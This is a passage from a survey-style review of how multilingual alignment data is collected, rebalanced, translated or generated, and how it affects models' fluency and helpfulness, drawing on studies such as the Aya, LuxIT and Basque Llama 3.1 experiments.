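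The same study offers some evidence on how much voters' language matters. The French ranking has a rank correlation of 0.79 with Arena's overall ranking and 0.78 with Arena's ranking for French alone (a value of 1 would mean identical order). The two comparisons cover slightly different sets of models, but French voters do not seem to prefer very different models from Arena's mostly English-speaking voters. Most leading models write French well, so this result is weak evidence about languages in which some models are barely fluent.

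### Panels and quotas

With a panel, the organiser recruits people, usually for pay, and decides in advance how many judgements to collect in each language. Meta recruited people in several countries for its Community Alignment dataset. *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller example in a single language. It has 522 requests in Indonesian, some new and some adapted from existing material, covering ten kinds of task, including safety, translation and mathematics. Five models answered each request. Two groups of native speakers then rated every answer for relevance and fluency and chose the best answer to each request. Five answers make ten pairs per request, or 5,220 in total, and the finished dataset has 4,099 of them.

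The main benefit of a quota is that it provides enough data in languages that few visitors use. Estimating how often one model beats another to within five percentage points takes about 400 votes. If one vote in 600 is in Arabic, as in the LMSYS audit, an arena would need about 240,000 votes on that pair of models to get 400 in Arabic, while a panel would need only the 400. The organiser can also make sure that each language has requests about safety or medicine, which visitors might not send.

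A panel can also measure agreement, because several people judge the same answers, whereas almost every vote in an arena is about a different conversation. IndoPref's two groups agreed very closely, scoring 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

At the 30 Canadian dollars an hour that Cohere paid its annotators, and assuming five minutes per comparison, the Basque arena's votes would have cost about 32,000 dollars and compar:IA's about 625,000. Even with unpaid voters, someone must pay for the models' answers. Zhao and colleagues had to suspend WildChat's GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 because of their budget.

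Quotas also require someone to choose the languages, and a panel collects no data in a language missing from its list. WildChat has more than 100 requests in each of 68 languages, though nobody planned for any of them. Panel members also respond to a brief, so their requests may be less like what people ask when they want something for themselves.

Setting the number of judgements to collect in a language does not make the annotators representative of its speakers. Wiyono and colleagues had few annotators, from a fairly narrow demographic range, for a language with more than 200 million speakers. Their two groups may have agreed closely partly because the annotators were similar. Avoiding this requires costly recruitment across ages, professions and levels of education, as AI4Bharat did for its recordings.

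## How developers change the language mix before training

A quota sets a dataset's language balance while people are writing it, but developers can change the balance afterwards. Few train on a volunteer dataset exactly as its organisers released it. They pick out the best items, drop languages their model can't handle, add other datasets and decide how often each item appears in training. The model trains on the language mix that results from these steps.

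### Selecting and filtering

Even simply selecting the best items changes the language shares. In OpenAssistant, keeping only the best-rated path through each conversation tree raises the Spanish share from about a quarter to a third, and keeping only finished trees removes nearly all the Korean data.

Developers also drop languages that their model wasn't pretrained on. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) describe training a model on the Aya volunteers' data. They started from Google's mT5, whose 101 pretraining languages had been the project's original list, because a model has trouble learning a language in fine-tuning if that language wasn't in its pretraining data. mT5 wasn't pretrained on Wolof, so they removed the Wolof items, leaving about 199,500 items in 64 languages.

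Licensing restrictions can rule out most of the available datasets. For *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) wanted instruction data that companies could use freely. They considered 59 datasets and rejected 45, mostly because a proprietary model had written some of the content and its terms of service forbid training competing models on its output. The finished collection has 502,818 items in five languages they chose for industrial reasons: English, German, Spanish, French and Italian.

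Filtering for quality does not always change the language mix much. Reviewers for the Aya model inspected xP3x, a huge collection that uses fill-in templates to turn older language-processing datasets into prompts. They removed half of the English templates and about a third of the others. English and non-English items still shrank by similar amounts, 19.7% and 18.3%, because some templates produce far more items than others.

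### Volunteer data inside larger mixtures

Most developers combine a volunteer dataset with many others. The Tülu 3 mixture, which the Allen Institute for AI published with its *Tulu 3* (2024) models, has about 939,000 items. According to *DynamixSFT* (2025), 100,000 of them come from Aya and 7,000 from OpenAssistant. *Fixing It in Post* sorts the mixture by purpose and lists Aya as the only dataset in the multilingual category.

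Aya probably supplied most of the non-English text in Tülu 3. If the 100,000 Aya items have the same language mix as the full Aya dataset, about 98,000 are in languages other than English. The other main source is a set of 100,000 WildChat conversations, of which about 47,000 would be non-English if they matched WildChat overall. Aya would then account for roughly two-thirds of the non-English total. However, the Aya items, which cover 65 languages, make up only 11% of the training mixture.

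Other developers then reuse the whole mixture. *Nile-Chat* (2025), a model for Egyptian Arabic, reuses the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 data, including the 100,000 Aya items. The choices that Aya's volunteers made in 2023 can therefore affect models whose developers had no contact with the project.

Preference data follows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that 6,500 of the roughly 262,000 answer pairs in Dolci-Instruct-DPO, an open preference dataset, are multilingual. These pairs, about 2.5% of the total, are based on Aya. Their rejected answers are on average five times as long as the preferred ones, so a model might learn to write shorter answers in other languages without learning much else about what speakers like.

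Some developers also add instruction data to the last part of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that including instructions and worked reasoning at that stage raised the base model's average test score from 48.8 to 50.7. When developers do this, the language shares of the fine-tuning data describe only part of the instruction data the model has seen.

The Aya model has the best-documented change in language mix. Its developers had 203 million items to choose from and enough computing time to train on 25 million. They gave each source a fixed share of the training, regardless of how many items it contained. The last column of the table is each source's training share times 25 million, divided by the number of items in that source.

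| Source | Items | Share of available items | Share of training | Average times the model sees each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xP3x | 168 million | 82.7% | 15% | 0.02 |
| Templates by Aya contributors | 18.9 million | 9.3% | 1.5% | 0.02 |
| Machine-translated datasets | 7.5 million | 3.7% | 47.5% | 1.6 |
| Machine-written answers, translated | 6.8 million | 3.3% | 22.5% | 0.8 |
| Other open datasets, including OpenAssistant | 1.65 million | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
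| Aya volunteers' items | 199,500 | 0.1% | 10% | 12.5 |

English fell from 21.5% of the available items to 8.1% of the training mix. Üstün and colleagues give the share of low-resource languages in each source. Weighting those shares by the table's columns suggests that low-resource languages rose from about 15% to about 43%. About 36 of those 43 percentage points came from translated text, and fewer than six came from the volunteers.

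Malagasy has the most items in the volunteer data, 4.7 times as many as the average language, but mixing in translated sources reduces that ratio to 1.6. The translated sources cover 93 languages fairly evenly, and each language's portion makes up about 0.75% of the training data. With the volunteers' items included, Malagasy's share is about 1.5% and the average language's is about 0.9%.

### The sampling rule

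Setting a share by hand for each of a hundred languages would be tedious, so developers often use a formula. If language $l$ has $n_l$ items, the probability that the next training item is in that language is

$$p_l = \frac{n_l^{\,a}}{\sum_k n_k^{\,a}}$$

The sum runs over all the languages, and the developer chooses an exponent $a$ between 0 and 1. Each language keeps its share of the data when $a = 1$, and all languages get equal shares when $a = 0$. Values in between reduce the differences but don't remove them, because raising numbers to a power below 1 shrinks large ones proportionally more than small ones.

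The table applies the rule to three languages from OpenAssistant's first release: English with 71,956 messages, Spanish with 43,061 and Thai with 3,042.

| Exponent $a$ | English | Spanish | Thai | Effective number of languages | How often each Thai item appears, relative to $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 36.5% | 2.6% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 39.1% | 10.4% | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 44.6% | 38.2% | 17.2% | 2.7 | 6.7 |
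| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.0 | 12.9 |

At an exponent of 0.3, a training run of 118,059 draws (the total number of messages) would include about 20,400 Thai draws. Because there are only 3,042 Thai messages, the run would use each one 6.7 times on average. It would use each English message only 0.73 times on average, so it would miss some entirely. Thai's share rises because the run repeats the same Thai text and includes less varied English text.

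Spanish's share hardly changes, because its lead over Thai and its gap behind English both shrink. The rule uses only item counts, so it treats a language that is large because it has many speakers the same as one that is large because of a popular video.

Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) used a sampling exponent of 0.3 in *AFROSCOPE* to build a corpus for recognising which of 640 African languages a text is in. The ten largest languages make up 9% of the corpus's sentences, compared with 29% in the largest source collection. Because 73% of that collection came from the Bible, they applied the same rule to kinds of text within each language. The Bible still makes up 53.5% of the new corpus, because many of these languages had little other text to sample.

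### Repeating the work of a few people

Repetition is riskier when few people wrote the text. A model trained on the same items many times can overfit, which means it memorises their wording instead of learning how to answer similar requests. If one person wrote all the items in a language, as happened with Zulu and Sindhi in Aya, the repeated wording is that person's own. At its final settings, the Aya model would have been trained on the only Zulu writer's items, including any spelling mistakes and favourite phrases, about a dozen times.

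Üstün and colleagues raised the volunteers' share to 25% of the training data, which meant repeating each item more than 30 times. Of the three mixtures they compared, this one generally had the lowest average results. They attribute this to the volunteer dataset's small size rather than its quality, and suspect overfitting. The comparison can't confirm this, because raising the volunteers' share also lowered the share of translated text.

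Developers can limit the problem by capping how many times they repeat text. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model covering 34 European languages and repeated text in the smaller languages at most about 2.5 times. Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, had around 10 million tokens of text against 397 billion in English. Under the sampling rule with an exponent of 0.3, the model would have seen each Latgalian token more than a thousand times as often as each English one.

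The cap left the languages very unequal, so the developers also varied the mix over time. They sampled languages evenly in the first 7.5% of training and the last 25%, and used proportions closer to those in the available data in between. Developers could apply the same schedule to alignment data, but neither the cap nor the schedule would add writers to a dataset with only one Zulu writer.

### Translation as a substitute

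Translating English data gives every language many items at once. For the Aya Collection, the larger resource that includes the volunteers' dataset, Singh and colleagues machine-translated 19 datasets into 101 languages with NLLB, a translation model from Meta. The version used to train the Aya model has about 81,000 translated items per language, compared with about 3,100 per language that the volunteers wrote or edited. For most of the English datasets, Üstün and colleagues drew a different random sample for each language, so the languages did not all get the same questions.

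The quality of the result depends on the translator. Singh and colleagues report ChrF++ scores, which measure how closely a machine translation matches a human one. The method cuts both texts into short overlapping sequences of characters and words. $P$ is the fraction of the machine translation's sequences that also occur in the human version, and $R$ is the fraction of the human version's sequences that the machine reproduced. The score combines them, with more weight on $R$:

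$$F = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

Identical texts score 100. NLLB's scores for translating out of English averaged 48.17 and ranged from 10.9 to 69.6 across languages. Two good translations can use different words, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad translation, but a score near 11 means the two texts have very little in common.

These scores come from a standard set of test sentences, and the translated training data could be better or worse. Singh and colleagues call their reading of the scores optimistic. When they looked at the output, they found so many errors in Arabic written in Latin script and Minangkabau written in Arabic script that they removed both.

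The test requests that Cohere paid editors to correct, 200 in each of six languages, give a more direct measure of quality.

| Language | Requests the editors changed | Edits per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 41.0% | 10.8 |
| French | 84.5% | 5.6 |
| Hindi | 60.0% | 6.2 |
| Russian | 86.5% | 37.4 |
| Serbian | 72.5% | 9.1 |
| Spanish | 75.5% | 9.1 |

The editors changed about as many French requests as Russian ones, but most of the French changes were small, while the Russian changes affected more than a third of the words. Only three or four people worked on each language, so the first column partly measures how strict they were. All six are high-resource languages, and nobody did a similar check for the languages that depend most on translation.

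One of the faulty requests read "Alburno o Cansado". *Alburno* is Spanish for a fish called the bleak, and "o cansado" means "or tired". Singh and colleagues don't print the English original, but the translator probably mistook the adjective "bleak", meaning gloomy, for the name of the fish. A Spanish speaker could not guess what the request was about, and a model trained on such an item would learn to answer nonsense as if it made sense.

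A request can also be translated correctly but make little sense in the new language. For example, the same source includes an English question about why American football is called football when the players mainly use their hands. There is little reason to ask this in a language that uses a different word for the sport. Reviewers removed requests like this from the test set, but the training data includes translations of all 15,000 items in the source.

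Even so, every translated dataset with enough votes received more approval than disapproval from Aya's contributors. As a group, the volunteers' own items had the highest approval, at 81%. These figures are averages across languages, however, and the Sinhala ambassador found that most of the translations into Sinhala made little sense.

Closer human supervision can produce much better translations. Baiamonte and colleagues had a linguist for each language write the instructions for the translating model. A second expert then judged samples without knowing how they had been produced, and the team revised the instructions until that expert was satisfied. In the final samples, annotators approved between 76% and 100% of the translated items, depending on the dataset and language. The method was tested on four of the largest languages in Europe, and Baiamonte and colleagues say it is unclear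 how well it would work for low-resource languages.

Translation can bring a language's item count up to any target, but even a perfect translation keeps the original dataset's topics instead of those the language's speakers would have chosen. The Telugu volunteers' Sathakam poems, for example, could not have come from translating an English dataset, because the English writers had no reason to include them.

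### Generating data in the language itself

A language model can also write new items directly in the target language. Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025), in *LuxIT*, did this for Luxembourgish, which has about 600,000 speakers. They started with articles that people had written in Luxembourgish for Wikipedia and the news site RTL. After removing short articles, lists and pages in other languages, they gave the remaining 83,334 articles to DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open Chinese model, and asked it to write three requests with answers based on each article.

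This produced 245,624 usable pairs. Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored each pair from 1 to 3 for language, accuracy, following the instruction and usefulness. The team discarded every pair that scored 1 on any criterion, most often accuracy, and kept 227,507. LuxIT thus has more items in Luxembourgish than the volunteer-built Aya dataset has in all 65 of its languages combined.

Three native speakers checked 100 pairs by the same rules, and their majority vote would have kept 69%, while the model had kept 92.6% of the full set. If 69% is right for the whole set, at least 58,000 of the published items would fail a human check. With a sample of only 100, however, the 69% estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

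The three speakers agreed only modestly about the quality of the language and no better than chance about accuracy, where nearly all their scores were high, so the human scores are not a firm standard either. The model's average score for language was close to theirs, but its scores matched theirs on only 57% of the items, so it was a poor guide to which items contained bad Luxembourgish.

The method only works if some model already writes the language well. Valline and colleagues chose DeepSeek because an earlier comparison had ranked its predecessor first for understanding and writing Luxembourgish. That model must have learned the language from existing text, and Luxembourgish has a large news archive and 80,000 Wikipedia articles. A language with much less text is less likely to have a capable model, though its speakers need the extra data most. If developers use a weak model anyway,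 they train the next model on its mistakes.

Köksal and colleagues, whose work Valline and colleagues discuss, reduce this dependence by using human-written text as the answer. They translate an article into English, have a model write a request that the article would answer, and translate only the request back into the original language. A model trained on this data still learns to write from native text, but an encyclopedia article is not a natural reply to most chatbot requests.

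LuxIT recovers some of the local subjects that translation misses, since its requests concern events and places in the Luxembourgish news, but it lacks requests from Luxembourgers. When Valline and colleagues had a model classify 100 pairs, 32 asked for a summary, 30 asked for facts from a text, 23 were other questions and 15 asked for an explanation. People also ask chatbots for advice, jokes and help with letters, but a model that starts from a news article rarely produces such requests. The team had 1.2 million readers' comments from the RTL site, which may have been the best available record of how ordinary speakers write, but left them out because they were short, often badly spelt and possibly biased.

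Data generated without local source texts can be local only on the surface. Baiamonte and colleagues generated 12,000 everyday conversations in each of four languages from short descriptions of social situations, and had a model replace the characters' American names with local ones. The descriptions come from an English-language database, so in a German conversation, the way Helena comforts Isaak may still follow American habits. Annotators approved at least 95% of the conversations, but they judged the quality of the text rather than whether the behavior was typical of the local culture.

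### Generating preferences

Preference data is harder to replace, because its purpose is to record what people like. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to generate it for Chinese without translation. To avoid English topics, they used the official catalogue of subjects taught at Chinese universities. GPT-4 wrote 27,715 requests across 724 subjects, and 65 models answered each one. To limit the cost, the team sorted the answers to each request into five groups by similarity and kept one from each. GPT-4 then compared these answers in pairs for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. The resulting dataset has 261,874 items, about 15 times as many as an existing Chinese dataset with human rankings.

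For this purpose, GPT-4 was a fairly good substitute for human judges. Three native speakers compared 300 pairs of answers, and any two speakers agreed on 77% to 80% of them. GPT-4 agreed with each speaker on 79% to 89%. All three speakers were doctoral students with interests in computer science, so older or less educated speakers might have agreed with GPT-4 less. The four criteria also leave out much of what could differ between cultures, such as how formal an answer should be or how directly it should contradict the user.

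The catalogue restores Chinese academic subjects, but the preferences still come from GPT-4. In Chinese, the developers could at least compare these preferences with reasonably consistent human judgements. The LuxIT annotators agreed so little with one another and with the model that a similar dataset in Luxembourgish would be difficult to check.

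## Effects on fluency and helpfulness

Developers can translate, generate or repeat data until every language has the same number of alignment items, but equal counts don't guarantee equally good answers. Comparing finished chatbots can't show how much the counts matter, because a language with little alignment data usually has little pretraining text as well, and either shortage could explain a chatbot's poor Bengali. Experiments that change one kind of data and hold the other fixed provide better evidence.

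### How answers fail

The most obvious failure is an answer in the wrong language, which researchers call language confusion. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) also counts replies that change language partway through. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) reports that small open models wrote a significant amount of English when they should have been summarising in other languages. One measure is the line-level pass rate, the fraction of answers in which every line is in the requested language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies it to 15 languages and treats it as more fundamental than quality scores, because an answer in English can't be used to judge a model's Korean.

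A model can also use the right language but write it badly. Bergmanis and colleagues asked professional editors to mark mistakes in Latvian text from three pretrained models. Their own model, TildeOpen, made fewer than one mistake per 100 words, while EuroLLM made three and Google's Gemma 2 almost ten. Other answers are fluent but wrong, incomplete or ignorant of local subjects. These failures don't always occur together, as Gemma 2 made the most mistakes in Latvian but had the best average scores on the team's three knowledge tests.

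### A few examples fix the choice of language

*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* is the closest study of how OpenAssistant's languages affect a model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, whose pretraining documents were about 90% English, on 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant. They then added Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French one at a time, replacing another 200 English conversations with each language, so that the total stayed at 3,200 and only the mix of languages changed.

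The first 200 Spanish conversations, about 6% of the data, made the model much more helpful in most of the other languages tested. Scores levelled off once the data included three languages. After that, the model did no better in languages with their own examples than in languages with none. Behaviour learned in one language carried over to others, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer.

The scoring method exaggerates how much the content of the answers improved. Another model, GPT-3.5, graded each answer from 1 to 6, and any answer in the wrong language automatically got a 1. If a model's answers all deserve a 4 for content, but it replies in English to 70% of German requests, its average on those requests is 1.9. If it learns to reply in German every time, the average rises to 4 even though the content is no better. Much of the measured gain could therefore come from the choice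 of language. On two multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to write, the multilingual data made no consistent difference.

In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which had very little text in Llama 2's pretraining data, fine-tuning taught the model to answer in the right language, but its answers were still mostly nonsense.

Small amounts of multilingual data also helped in other experiments from the same period. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, added 40 multilingual examples to an English instruction dataset. The model became substantially better at following instructions in other languages, including some not represented in the 40 examples. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared one model fine-tuned on several languages with separate models for each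 language. With the same amount of computation, the shared model did as well or better.

By this standard, many languages in OpenAssistant had more than enough data. Vietnamese made up only 0.6% of the first release, but that was 952 messages. A small share of a large dataset can be enough to teach a model to answer in the user's language.

Staying in the right language is easy to teach partly because the model usually has a suitable word available. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) used text chosen to provoke language switching in Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model, and examined the moments when it was at risk of switching. At those moments, the model ranked a wrong-language token first 57% of the time, but a right-language token was among its top three choices 99% of the time. Blocking tokens from unwanted languages can therefore prevent many switches without retraining.

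Badly designed data can also cause models to answer in the wrong language. *CC-Tuning* (2025) found that this happened frequently with a training method that often paired requests with answers in a different language. *LuxInstruct* (2025) pairs requests in other languages with answers in Luxembourgish to avoid machine translation, which can make answers unnatural. A model trained only on such pairs might learn to answer German questions in Luxembourgish.

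Training models to stop answering in the wrong language can also lower their test scores. In *TLPO* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning to stop wrong-language answers in Chinese lowered the models' average score on ten tests from 59.3 to 49.1. Training on preferred and rejected answers lowered it only to 59.1.

### Did the Spanish surplus help Spanish speakers?

Nobody appears to have tested whether OpenAssistant's large share of Spanish improved models' Spanish. The experiment with Llama 2 used 200 conversations each in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French, so Spanish had no larger share than the other four. The researchers also trained a model on all 9,846 top-rated conversations, including the extra Spanish ones, but they did not compare it with a model trained on less Spanish.

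A manual reading of a random sample of answers in three languages, done to check whether the automatic grades were reasonable, found Spanish slightly worse than English and slightly better than German. Llama 2's pretraining data had a little less Spanish than German (0.13% of documents against 0.17%), so the amount of pretraining text doesn't explain why Spanish did better than German. However, the check was informal and the difference was small.

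Two other results from the study suggest that the surplus had little effect. Spreading 400 non-English conversations over more languages helped more than adding conversations in the same languages. Machine-translated conversations also worked about as well as ones volunteers wrote in the language. Neither result rules out a benefit in areas the tests didn't cover, such as knowledge of Spanish law or Mexican cooking.

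A developer could test this directly by training one model on the full dataset and another on a version with only as much Spanish as French, then asking Spanish speakers to compare them. The training would take little compute, since the runs with the smaller Llama 2 model took about eight hours each on two consumer graphics cards.

### The Basque experiment

Sainz and colleagues varied both kinds of data in a much larger experiment on Basque, which has about a thousandth as much text as English in the Common Crawl web archive. They used three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model): the pretrained base model, that model after further pretraining on Basque, and Meta's Instruct version, which was already trained as an assistant.

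They then trained these models on different combinations of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions. The Basque text consisted of 4.3 million documents, including news and Wikipedia articles. The Instruct model generated the million English instruction items, so that a stronger model's knowledge would not affect the results. The Basque-adapted base model then translated these items into Basque.

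After leaving out redundant combinations, the team had 18 versions, including the unchanged Instruct model. They tested these on 27 benchmarks (14 in Basque, nine in English and four in Spanish). Basque speakers also compared the versions' answers in the two-week arena. In each cell below, the first number is the average accuracy on the Basque benchmarks and the second is the arena score.

| Starting model | Basque text added | No instructions added | English instructions | Basque instructions | Both |
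|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No | – | – | 52.9 / 896 | 54.3 / 915 |
| Base | Yes | – | 60.9 / 1017 | 59.0 / 985 | 61.2 / 1025 |
| Basque-adapted base | No | – | 60.9 / 1005 | 59.6 / 991 | 61.0 / 1008 |
| Basque-adapted base | Yes | – | 59.4 / 1005 | 59.5 / 982 | 60.7 / 1022 |
| Instruct | No | 51.8 / 722 | – | 56.8 / 918 | 57.5 / 936 |
| Instruct | Yes | 62.7 / 942 | 64.2 / 1038 | 63.7 / 1050 | 64.2 / 1050 |

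Basque text made the biggest difference. The unchanged Instruct model scored 51.8 on the benchmarks and 722 in the arena. Training it on Basque text and English instructions raised these scores to 64.2 and 1038. A 316-point arena lead means winning about 86% of contests on the usual arena scale, or 69% by the formula as the team printed it. Adding Basque text to the base or Instruct model raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points and the arena score by about 90 to 130, even when the models were also trained on Basque instructions.

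Basque instructions helped a lot when the model was trained on no other Basque text, raising the Instruct model's accuracy by 5 points and its arena score by 196. For models that were also trained on other Basque text, using Basque instead of English instructions made little difference, changing accuracy by between -1.9 and +0.2 points and the arena score by between -32 and +12. Using instructions in both languages gave the most consistent results.

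The individual benchmarks show what each kind of data taught the Instruct model.

| Data added | Basque grammar | Basque language exams | Local knowledge | Grade-school maths in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| Basque instructions | 83.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 27.2 |
| Basque text | 92.7 | 52.1 | 66.3 | 48.4 |
| Basque text and English instructions | 91.4 | 52.8 | 65.2 | 54.0 |
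| Basque text and Basque instructions | 91.8 | 52.1 | 66.1 | 46.4 |

The translated instructions taught the model a good deal of grammar but nothing measurable about the Basque Country. This is unsurprising, since an American company's model had generated the original items in English. Basque text raised the local knowledge score by 21 points, and some of this gain carried over to English, where the score on the local questions rose from 50.5 to 63.2. In maths, however, English instructions produced the best score in Basque.

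The Instruct model was a better starting point than either base model. It had learned to follow instructions, mainly from data in larger languages, and kept much of that ability while learning Basque. Teaching the base model Basque first and instruction following afterwards worked no better than teaching both together.

Improving the Instruct model's Basque made it worse in other languages. Training on Basque text alone lowered its score on English maths problems from 87.2 to 68.4 and on Spanish ones from 78.8 to 61.2. Adding English instructions brought these scores back up to 81.2 and 73.2. In a preliminary test, using four million instructions instead of one million changed average accuracy by less than a point, and the answers seemed worse in the team's own small arena.

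The team then trained the 70-billion-parameter Instruct model on Basque text and English instructions, without any Basque instructions. The table compares it with leading commercial models from 2024 on nine Basque benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark average | Local knowledge | Arena, overall | Arena, quality of Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 70B, unchanged | 68.1 | 53.5 | – | – |
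| Same model, adapted to Basque | 77.5 | 77.7 | 1141 | 1083 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 74.8 | 1188 | 1093 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.5 | 80.5 | 1153 | 1082 |

Voters rated the adapted model's Basque about as highly as the commercial models', though GPT-4o was clearly ahead overall. Even the unchanged 70-billion-parameter model performed worse on local subjects than the 8-billion-parameter models trained on Basque text.

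All the Basque instructions in the experiment were machine-translated, so it doesn't show what effect a million requests and answers from Basque-speaking volunteers would have had. The translation also changed some instructions in odd ways. For example, one request to translate a sentence into English became a request to translate it into Basque. Sainz and colleagues plan to try instructions written by people.

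### Safety and bias in the Basque models

The team also checked whether the models kept the safety training Meta had given the Instruct version. They wrote 50 prompts about self-harm, drugs, child exploitation, terrorism and explicit content, some dangerous and some harmless but similar-looking. Three people reviewed the answers. To test for bias, the team used questions that can lead a model to choose a stereotype over the correct answer.

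| Model | Unsafe answers, Basque | Unsafe answers, English | Bias test accuracy, Basque | Bias test accuracy, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct, unchanged | 8% | 4% | 71.0% | 87.7% |
| 8B Instruct, adapted | 24% | 16% | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| 8B base, adapted | 44% | 20% | 51.7% | 72.4% |
| 70B Instruct, unchanged | 20% | 8% | 84.9% | 95.3% |
| 70B Instruct, adapted | 4% | 4% | 85.3% | 94.4% |

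The adapted models all learned from Basque text and English instructions. Those that started from Instruct did better than the one that started from the base model, which suggests that some of Meta's safety training carried over into Basque. The unchanged 8B model's low rate of unsafe answers in Basque is misleading, because the model often misunderstood the request and wrote something incoherent, which was harmless but useless.

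The safety figures are very imprecise. All the percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 dangerous prompts, so the fall from 20% to 4% in the larger model is a difference of only four answers. The bias results are more reliable. They hardly changed when the team adapted an Instruct model, and every model did worse in Basque than in English. Models almost never refused a harmless request.

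### Preferences also carry over between languages

Fewer experiments vary the languages of preference data. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues compared preference training in English alone with training in up to 23 languages. Multilingual training worked significantly better, and the improvement grew with the number of languages and examples. Models also improved in languages that the preference data didn't include. Training worked best when the model kept generating new answers to be scored instead of learning from a fixed collection.

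Adding languages kept helping for longer than in the instruction experiments, where scores levelled off after two or three languages. This may be because choosing between two adequate answers requires finer judgements than choosing the right language. That explanation is only a guess, since the two kinds of study also used different models and tests.

Wiyono and colleagues tested whether models can judge Indonesian answers as Indonesian speakers do. R3 14B, a reward model with no specific training for Indonesian, picked the answer people preferred in 71.9% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 12 models tested, at 74.3%. R3 14B agreed with people on 82.6% of pairs for open questions but only 50.4% for translation, no better than guessing.

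### From Aya to Tiny Aya

The Aya models are the main examples of assistants built with data from volunteers in many languages. Üstün and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first Aya model was much better than earlier open models covering a similar number of languages, in both automatic tests and human judgements. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the volunteers' data, which made up only a tenth of the training mix.

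Cohere's next models, Aya 23 and Aya Expanse, covered only 23 languages. Tiny Aya (Salamanca et al., 2026) covers 70 and, at 3.35 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a phone. Its languages include Malagasy, Zulu and Wolof, the last of which was missing from the first Aya model.

Tiny Aya comes in one pretrained version and four trained to follow instructions. According to Cohere's *Tiny Aya* documentation, one of the four is best balanced across all 70 languages, and the others are best for particular regions, one for West Asia and Africa, one for South Asia, and one for Europe and the Asia-Pacific. If all four share the same pretraining, the regional differences must come from later training, which would be evidence that the alignment mix matters. Cohere's description alone doesn't show how large the differences are.

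Independent results for Tiny Aya are mixed. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared open models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that Tiny Aya was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most resources and underperformed in those with fewer. Tiny Aya looked better in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), which tested versions that write out their reasoning before answering.

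| Model | English | Amharic | Estonian | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, trained to reason in English | 75.0 | 74.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| Tiny Aya, trained to reason in the user's language | 70.0 | 63.6 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.0 | 70.0 | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| Magistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 88.0 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 70.7 |

Tiny Aya's English-reasoning version did almost as well in Amharic as in English, while the much larger Magistral Small scored 27 points lower in Amharic than in English. But Magistral Small was well ahead in Estonian and Greek. The English-reasoning version also beat the other Tiny Aya version by five points in English, where both should reason in the same language. Part of its advantage in other languages may therefore come from better training rather than from reasoning in English.

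*EuroAlpaca* (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya separately in 36 European languages and measured how closely its answers matched reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, the score rose from 0.162 to 0.238 with plain machine-translated data and to 0.245 with the project's localised data. The quality of the Nynorsk data therefore made little difference on this test. The large initial gain may be a special case, because the model could have been answering in Bokmål, the more common standard, before fine-tuning.

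Research on Tiny Aya's internal workings may help explain cross-lingual transfer. In Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), one team reports that the model uses most of its internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, across languages, while a smaller set responds to particular languages or scripts. Training that changes a shared feature in English could therefore also affect the model's responses in Swahili. Another team found that models often relied on shallow cues when a request's language did not match its cultural setting. A model can apply what it learned about giving helpful answers to another language without learning the customs where the user lives.

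### Why the studies seem to disagree

Shaham and colleagues found a substantial benefit from 40 multilingual examples, while Sainz and colleagues found little benefit from replacing a million English instructions with Basque ones. The two studies made different comparisons. Shaham and colleagues compared using no multilingual examples with using a few, which can teach a model to reply in the user's language. Llama 3.1, the model Sainz and colleagues trained, could already write Basque, though often with serious mistakes, so it had less of this to learn from Basque instructions.

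The base model also limits what alignment data can do. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* repeated its experiment with Llama 3, whose pretraining corpus was more than seven times as large as Llama 2's. With the same small sets of OpenAssistant conversations, Llama 3 gave much better answers than Llama 2 in Greek and Hindi, but its Icelandic remained poor. Falcon, whose main web corpus was almost 96% English, did well only in Chinese and some major European languages. The alignment data can't explain the difference between the two Llama models, but changes other than the larger corpus may have helped, and Meta doesn't publish Llama 3's language mix.

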